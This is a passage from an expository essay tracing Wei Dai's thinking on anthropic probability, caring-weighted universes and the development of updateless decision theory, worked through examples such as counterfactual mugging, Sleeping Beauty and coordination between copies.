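and therefore b·U_B(orange) > b·U_B(apple). Ranks 2 and 4 both have an orange in A, so preferring rank 2 requires

a·U_A(orange) + b·U_B(apple) > a·U_A(orange) + b·U_B(orange)

and therefore b·U_B(apple) > b·U_B(orange), which contradicts the first result. It doesn't help to change the weights, or to let a fruit have different values in the two universes. In a sum, the better fruit for B can't depend on what happens in A.

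This rule of standard theory makes sense when only one universe is real, because the meal in the other one never happens. If both are real, you can treat the pair of meals as a single outcome and rank the pairs however you like. Dai's example shows that a plain sum over universes can't represent some preferences that make sense if all the universes exist, but it isn't a counterexample to rational choice in general. Dai thought most people's preferences fit the sum, at least roughly, and that this is why probability has been so useful. He sketched a formal version two days later.

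Nelson found both examples convincing but not fatal, since a person can always overrule a formal theory in odd cases. Dai replied that an AI might have no such "escape hatches".

### Valuing measure itself

Nelson suggested an alternative in which you value the measures of experiences. Dai answered with an offer. Somebody tosses a fair coin. Heads, and you are vaporised instantly. Tails, and your measure exactly doubles, perhaps because a copy of your brain runs in step with the original. Suppose that both results happen, each with half the weight, and that your present measure is M. If you are selfish and care only about the measure of your own future experiences, you compare

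refuse: ½M + ½M = M
accept: ½ × 0 + ½ × 2M = M

and have no reason to refuse. Giving less value to each additional unit of measure doesn't help, provided the experiences are otherwise the same, because the totals are equal. Most people would surely refuse. Nelson had no answer, and added that he wanted to eat a real ice cream, not to have someone stimulate his neurons so that he imagined one. Dai took this to show that we care about more than experiences, so a decision theory has to allow for that.

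Yudkowsky's example of building an arrow that points at yourself raises a similar problem. If the arrow shortened the program that finds you by ten bits, it would multiply your measure by about a thousand without making your life any better. Marchal wondered who was supposed to read the arrow. *UDASSA* describes the same oddity without an arrow. As you walk around, your distance from whatever landmark the program starts from changes, so your measure changes too, though you don't feel any more or less real. Someone whose weights express caring can decline to care about arrows. But Dai's answer about the gas made the weight of a region depend on how hard it is to specify, and an arrow could change that too. To keep Dai's answer and still ignore the arrow, you need a reason why some locating bits matter and others don't.

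### Whether caring explains order

Nelson's last objection was that Dai had gone from saying that probability is an imperfect guide in moral questions to saying that there is no such thing. Dai responded by splitting the puzzle into two questions. The first was why we should expect the future to be lawful, and Dai gave the answer about caring. The second was why we live in an apparently lawful universe in the first place. Dai answered that somebody has to live in the lawful worlds, "so it might as well be us", borrowing a sentence that another member, Brent Meeker, had put forward as a question.

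Dai called this second answer tentative, and it is weak. It would work equally well for people who saw chaos, or for someone who won the lottery every day. The answer about caring is more useful, because it implies that you should prepare for tomorrow as though the laws will hold. But it doesn't imply that they will. Your successors in the universe where the laws change are just as real, and you have only decided not to plan for them. Meeker objected that this got probability backwards, since he would much prefer a world in which he was rich, handsome and loved by all beautiful women, but didn't think it likely.

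A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* also asked why, if the weights are up to us, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes the way we want. One reply was that we don't in fact care only about those worlds. Another was that if a watertight proof that all worlds are real wouldn't make us put all our money into lottery tickets, we already care more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this was a good point, but remembered that wishing had never worked. That memory doesn't settle the matter, because people with the same memory also live in worlds where wishes are about to start coming true.

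Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, accepts that the weights express caring but denies that most of his caring follows simplicity. He gives simple worlds about 0.1% of his caring and spreads the rest over others, such as the most dramatic ones. He still acts mostly for the simple worlds, because he sees simple laws around him and has little idea how his actions here could help the dramatic ones. He gives his actions a 0.1% chance of helping them, then cuts that to a quarter because the story is so contrived. The other worlds then have a weight of about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% for the simple ones, so they make up a fifth of the total. After further allowances for not knowing what would help, he puts their share at about 1%, and admits that the numbers are more or less made up.

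Matolcsi suspects that people who say they simply care about simple worlds have already learned from physics that such worlds are likely. If so, Dai's answer has the explanation backwards, and we care about lawful worlds because we expect to go on living in one. Dai could reply that when every kind of world exists, there is no further fact about which kind we will go on living in. His account then explains why it is reasonable to act as if the laws will hold, but only for people who already care more about worlds where they do.

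## From the mailing list to updateless decision theory

If the weights on universes express how much you care about them, you still need a way to work out what your choice does in each universe when many of them contain someone exactly like you. Dai had been working on this problem since 2001, and his answer became updateless decision theory.

### Three attempts, 2001 to 2006

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that you are one observer rather than another. It needs a reference class, the set of observers you might have been, and nobody could agree on what belongs in it. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, tried to do without a reference class. He imagined an oracle, an unconscious question-answering machine built to promote a goal such as social welfare. Most reference classes would exclude it. The oracle simulates all possible worlds and finds every instance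 of itself that has significant measure and faces the same question. For each possible answer, it estimates what would happen if all those instances gave that answer, and then it picks the best one.

Dai thought conscious beings could decide in the same way. Suppose you have to bet on a coin that has already landed. Some copies of you are in worlds where it landed heads and some are in worlds where it landed tails, and none of them can tell which kind of world they are in. You compare what happens if they all bet on heads with what happens if they all bet on tails, so you don't need the probability of heads.

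Jacques Mallah objected that any reasonable goal depends on the measure of conscious thoughts, so the bettor still has to know whether thoughts of having seen heads outweigh thoughts of having seen tails. He also argued that decision theory and anthropic reasoning have different purposes, since people use anthropic reasoning to find things out. Dai replied that you can care about any property of "the entire structure of computation", including whether a thought occurs in an emulated world or in your own. He added that if a belief has no effect on what you do, "you might as well believe anything". Mallah was right that Dai's approach still relied on measure, because the oracle ignores instances of itself with too little measure. But Dai had shown that the weights don't have to belong to conscious observers.

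The oracle's instances all want the same thing. Dai's work on games between copies in July 2002 had convinced him that this isn't always so, and in August he sent the list a more complicated framework. In it, you look for a strategy that is an equilibrium among all the observer-moments you might be. Leaving out a further average over possible causal effects, the value of a choice is

Σ P(s) × P(m given s) × u(m)

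Here s is a description of the whole multiverse, m is an observer-moment you might be, and u(m) is how good the result is if you are m. The formula brought back the probability of being a particular observer. But Dai noticed that you can raise that probability, lower the utility to match, and leave every decision unchanged. For example, a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 10 contribute as much as a probability of 0.25 and a utility of 20. He concluded that you can't say what the probabilities should be without also saying what the utilities should be. This is close to his later view that the weights express caring.

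Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, left out both the equilibrium and the probabilities. He listed five steps for an ideal decision-maker who is part of a mathematical structure:

1. Identify the structure that corresponds to your current observer-moment.
2. Identify the larger structures that contain it.
3. Decide which of those you care about.
4. Work out what each of your options would lead to in each of them.
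5. Take the option whose consequences you prefer overall.

Dai argued that a difference between physical and mathematical existence would not affect these steps, because you couldn't tell which of the structures containing you exist physically, and you could care about the others anyway. Brent Meeker objected that this puts you both inside the structure and outside it, making decisions. Dai answered that a structure can itself care and decide, but that it can't skip the steps and deduce its own decision, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later called this message "a 2006 proto-UDT".

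### The sketch of October 2007

Dai's next version came on 28 October 2007, a month after the posts against UD+ASSA, in the thread that Nelson had started. Let S be a description of the multiverse. If every mathematical structure exists, S is a list of mathematical statements, each marked true or false. Let E be all your memories and observations, and let C(E, A) be everything that follows logically if everyone with experiences E chooses A. You prefer A to B if and only if you prefer

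S ∪ C(E, A) to S ∪ C(E, B)

where ∪ means that you combine the two sets of statements. For simplicity, Dai assumed that you know all of mathematics except the parts that depend on your own decision.

This rule contains no probabilities or weights. They appear only if your preferences let you divide the multiverse into regions S₁, S₂ and so on, and rank multiverses by the sum P(S₁)U(S₁) + P(S₂)U(S₂) + …. P then represents how much you care about each region. The apple-and-orange preferences can't be expressed as such a sum, but the general rule allows them.

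Dai was fairly confident that the rule had no counterintuitive implications, mainly because it was too weak to have any. Nelson saw the same weakness and asked what anyone gained from such a general model. Dai answered that every more specific theory he knew gave unacceptable results, and that the model made anthropic puzzles easier to think about. You ask whether you would prefer a multiverse in which people in our situation act as if doom is near, instead of asking whether the Doomsday argument is sound.

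Meeker pointed out that the answer might depend on whether doom is near. On Dai's view, it is near for some people with our experiences and not for others. Preparing for it helps the first group and leaves the second somewhat worse off, so your answer depends on how much weight you give each group. Dai's sketch leaves those weights up to you, so choosing them is no easier than deciding whether doom is near.

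### What LessWrong added

On 13 August 2009 Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that February. Dai described the post as a synthesis of ideas from the forum and a few of his own. He wrote it because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his timeless decision theory soon; Yudkowsky's paper came out in 2010. In that theory, you choose as if you were setting the result of your mind's calculation everywhere it runs, including inside a machine that predicts you. Dai also credited Hal Finney with getting "pretty close" to some of the post's ideas on the everything-list in July 2002.

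Dai asked the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. You have your own source code, S, and an input, X, which contains all your memories and sensory data. You must choose an output, Y. The most immediate consequence is that every program that runs S on X gets Y back. Your choice also affects any program that uses a different algorithm that always gives the same output as S. You can treat the physical universe as one more program that contains S.

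S comes with a list of programs it cares about, P₁, P₂ and so on, and a utility function U. An execution history, E₁ for the first program, is everything that happens when the program runs. For every possible Y, S estimates what the histories would be if it gave that output, and it chooses the Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

Most of this has a counterpart in what Dai wrote in 2007:

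| Idea in 2007 | Form in 2009 |
|---|---|
| You don't sample yourself from a set of observers | S chooses one output for every place where it receives X |
| Weights express caring | The weights on programs are part of the agent's preferences |
| The values of separate universes need not add up | U applies to the whole list of histories at once |
| Uncomputable universes may exist | A universe can be any mathematical object that contains S |

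P_Y is still a probability, but it measures ignorance of mathematics. Once S's output is fixed, each program has only one possible history, which S may be unable to work out. Dai left the estimating to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the use of expected utility here a temporary placeholder.

The third row of the table relates to a problem Dai had raised earlier in 2009, in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. Under this axiom, a standard requirement of rational choice, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds. Dai thought this made sense for uncertainty about the state of the world, but not for uncertainty about which observer you are. In the second case, both results happen, as with the fruit in two universes.

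*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who called expected utility maximisation a mistake because the arguments for it assume that you stop caring about worlds that your observations rule out. The essay also discusses Benja Fallenstein's opposing argument from 2012 that an agent choosing one complete plan in advance should still obey the independence axiom. Dai's formula is partly compatible with both points. It maximises expected utility over whole lists of histories, but lets the value of what happens in one world depend on what happens in another.

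Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, published in June 2012, includes Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, both standard in decision theory. Much of the rest had been discussed on the everything-list, including Sleeping Beauty, quantum immortality, uncomputable physics and how to decide anything if all possible worlds exist. He traced the first item to something he wrote in 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would use probability once they could copy minds. Before he had the theory, he had even considered the idea that a decision can't change the universe's wavefunction and only selects which branch your consciousness continues into.

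### Paying Omega, and the die game as a program

Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced on LessWrong in March 2009. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

In Dai's version the AI starts with $100 and cares about its average balance over the two results. If Omega predicts perfectly, the averages are

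pay: ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050
refuse: ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100

The AI pays. An agent that first rules out the world with tails compares paying $0 with paying $100 and refuses. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of the two most common theories, causal and evidential decision theory, also refuse at this point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory by what it is evidence for. Omega doesn't have to be very accurate. With these sums, paying is better if it raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point.

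The example also shows how much Dai's view had changed since 2006. His five steps covered only structures that contain your current observer-moment. If Omega can predict you without simulating you, nobody in the world with tails has the experience of seeing heads, so the five steps leave that world out and you refuse. In the 2009 theory, a world matters if what happens there depends on S's output, even if you aren't in it.

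The theory still allows an agent to learn. In another of Dai's examples, an AI draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls, and states the probability of red before each draw. After one red ball, its input is "red". Its response to that input affects only the runs that began with a red ball, and in those runs four of the nine remaining balls are red. Its best answer is therefore 4/9, as in ordinary probability theory. The AI doesn't have to rule out the other runs, because its response to "red" has no effect on them.

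The die game from part 1 fits into the same form:

```
def P(die):
    copies = 91 if die == 0 else 1
    answers = [S("Is it 0?") for i in range(copies)]
    family_supported = (answers[0] == "yes") == (die == 0)
```

The program runs once for each number from 0 to 9, and each run has a weight of 0.1. S receives the same input every time, so it gives the same answer every time. If U depends only on whether the scientist supports the family, "no" is worth 0.9 and "yes" is worth 0.1, regardless of the 91 calls in the first run. If U instead measures hours of music, as in Papaioannou's selfish version, "yes" is worth 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 and "no" is worth 0.9. The copies matter only if U depends on them, and S never has to estimate its chance of being in the universe with the 0.

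### Copies who must choose differently

In the die game, all the copies see the same thing. Dai found a fault in how the theory handles copies that see different things, and published a correction on 18 February 2010. Suppose Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its number and chooses A or B. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing.

Under the 2009 theory, copy 1 considers what happens if S returns A on the input "1". The result depends on what S returns on the input "2", and nothing in the problem favours A or B there, so the two choices look equally good to copy 1. If both copies break the tie in the same way, such as by alphabetical order, they both choose A and get nothing.

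In the corrected version, UDT1.1, S chooses a complete plan that gives an output for every input:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

There is still a tie, between the two middle plans, but now it does no harm. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the two calculations as

UDT1: EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)
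UDT1.1: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where M is the mathematical intuition, E is a list of histories and f is a plan. The second calculation doesn't involve X. Both copies therefore do exactly the same sum and settle on the same plan, and only then does each look up his own number.

One commenter argued that the older version could also win if copy 1 had the intuition that copy 2 would choose B whenever copy 1 chose A. That is true, but the intuition then already contains the coordination it was supposed to produce. Another pointed out that the problem would remain without ties. Even if both copies preferred the second plan in the table to the third, copy 1 couldn't tell from his choice of A alone what copy 2 would do. *UDT1.01* compares the older version to a player who treats his own move as independent of everyone else's.

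A comment under the original 2009 post had come close to the correction. It suggested that the creator of S could imagine a giant table listing the best response to every input, and that S should output whatever the creator would have put there for the input it receives. In January 2011, Dai tried to fix other problems by proposing a further version, UDT2. When he reposted it in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, he wrote that he was not very happy with it.

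### What the theory left unsolved

In 2009 Dai named two gaps in the theory. One was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that you can't prove or disprove. The mathematical intuition has to do this, and in the mugging the decision depends on its estimate of how Omega's prediction varies with S's output. The other was how to translate what people want from the physical world into preferences about programs. In the die game, a line of the program represents whether the family gets its money, but nobody can point to such a line in a program for the real universe.

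A third difficulty is that the theory turns questions about which observer you are into questions about what you value. Take the version of Sleeping Beauty in which tails means one waking and heads means two. At every waking you can buy, for x dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If you add up the results of all wakings, buying is worthwhile when

½(1 − x) − ½(2x) > 0

so you will pay up to a third of a dollar. If you average over the wakings in each world, the second term becomes ½x and you will pay up to half a dollar. These are the two standard answers to the puzzle, one third and one half, and here they come from different ways of valuing the outcomes. Stuart Armstrong reached the same result in his anthropic decision theory of 2011, which also ties the decisions of copies together and does without a probability of being any one of them.

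One LessWrong commenter thought this merely hid the problem. The commenter argued that if you took part in many copying experiments, you would see some results more often than others, and there should be a fact about how often. Dai answered with an example in which two copies, B and C, join a person, A, in every round. Each guesses whether he is A, and a correct guess earns a cake. Only A survives to the next round. The survivor remembers having been A every time, but "not A" is still the better guess, because it wins two cakes per round instead of one.

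The commenter called this cheating, since the frequency changes only because the other copies die. Of everybody who learned his label, a third were A. The reply is fair because a probability of one third also favours guessing "not A". Dai's example shows that the survivors' memories are a poor guide to betting, but not that there is no correct frequency.

The theory also has no place for self-regarding values. U applies to the histories of whole programs, and nothing in a history marks one of the copies as you. Suppose you are about to be split into two copies, only one of which will get a cake. You have no reason to favour either copy beforehand, but afterwards each will want the cake for himself, so before the copying you would want to make them both less selfish. In a list of open problems from 2023, Dai wrote that UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that agents have no self-regarding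 values, although people seem to have them. One reply was that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and that people who don't are irrational.

In 2002, Dai abandoned the advice to think of yourself as both players because it failed when the players wanted different things. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) explained the finished theory with almost the same advice: "You're all your copies at once." The advice works there because all the copies share one utility function.

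Dai's 2023 list also includes a case in which agents who follow his theory do worse than others. A population consists mostly of UDT agents, with a few followers of causal decision theory whom nobody can identify. They meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. With the sentences from Dai's 2002 version, and a share p of UDT agents, cooperation costs those agents an average of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10 years

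If the UDT agents all defect, each serves five years, so they cooperate when p is above 5/9. The causal agents always defect. Against a UDT agent they serve three months, where a UDT agent would serve a year. Against another causal agent they serve five years, where a UDT agent would serve ten. Since they serve less time in both cases, they have no obvious reason to adopt Dai's theory.

One commenter replied that it is always an advantage to have other people wrongly believe that you will act as they do. Dai pointed out that in the reverse case, a few UDT agents among many causal ones gain nothing. He wrote in the same list that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. Two years later, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai (2025) listed UDASSA and UDT next to each other among the ideas whose problems he had tried to make clearer to other people.
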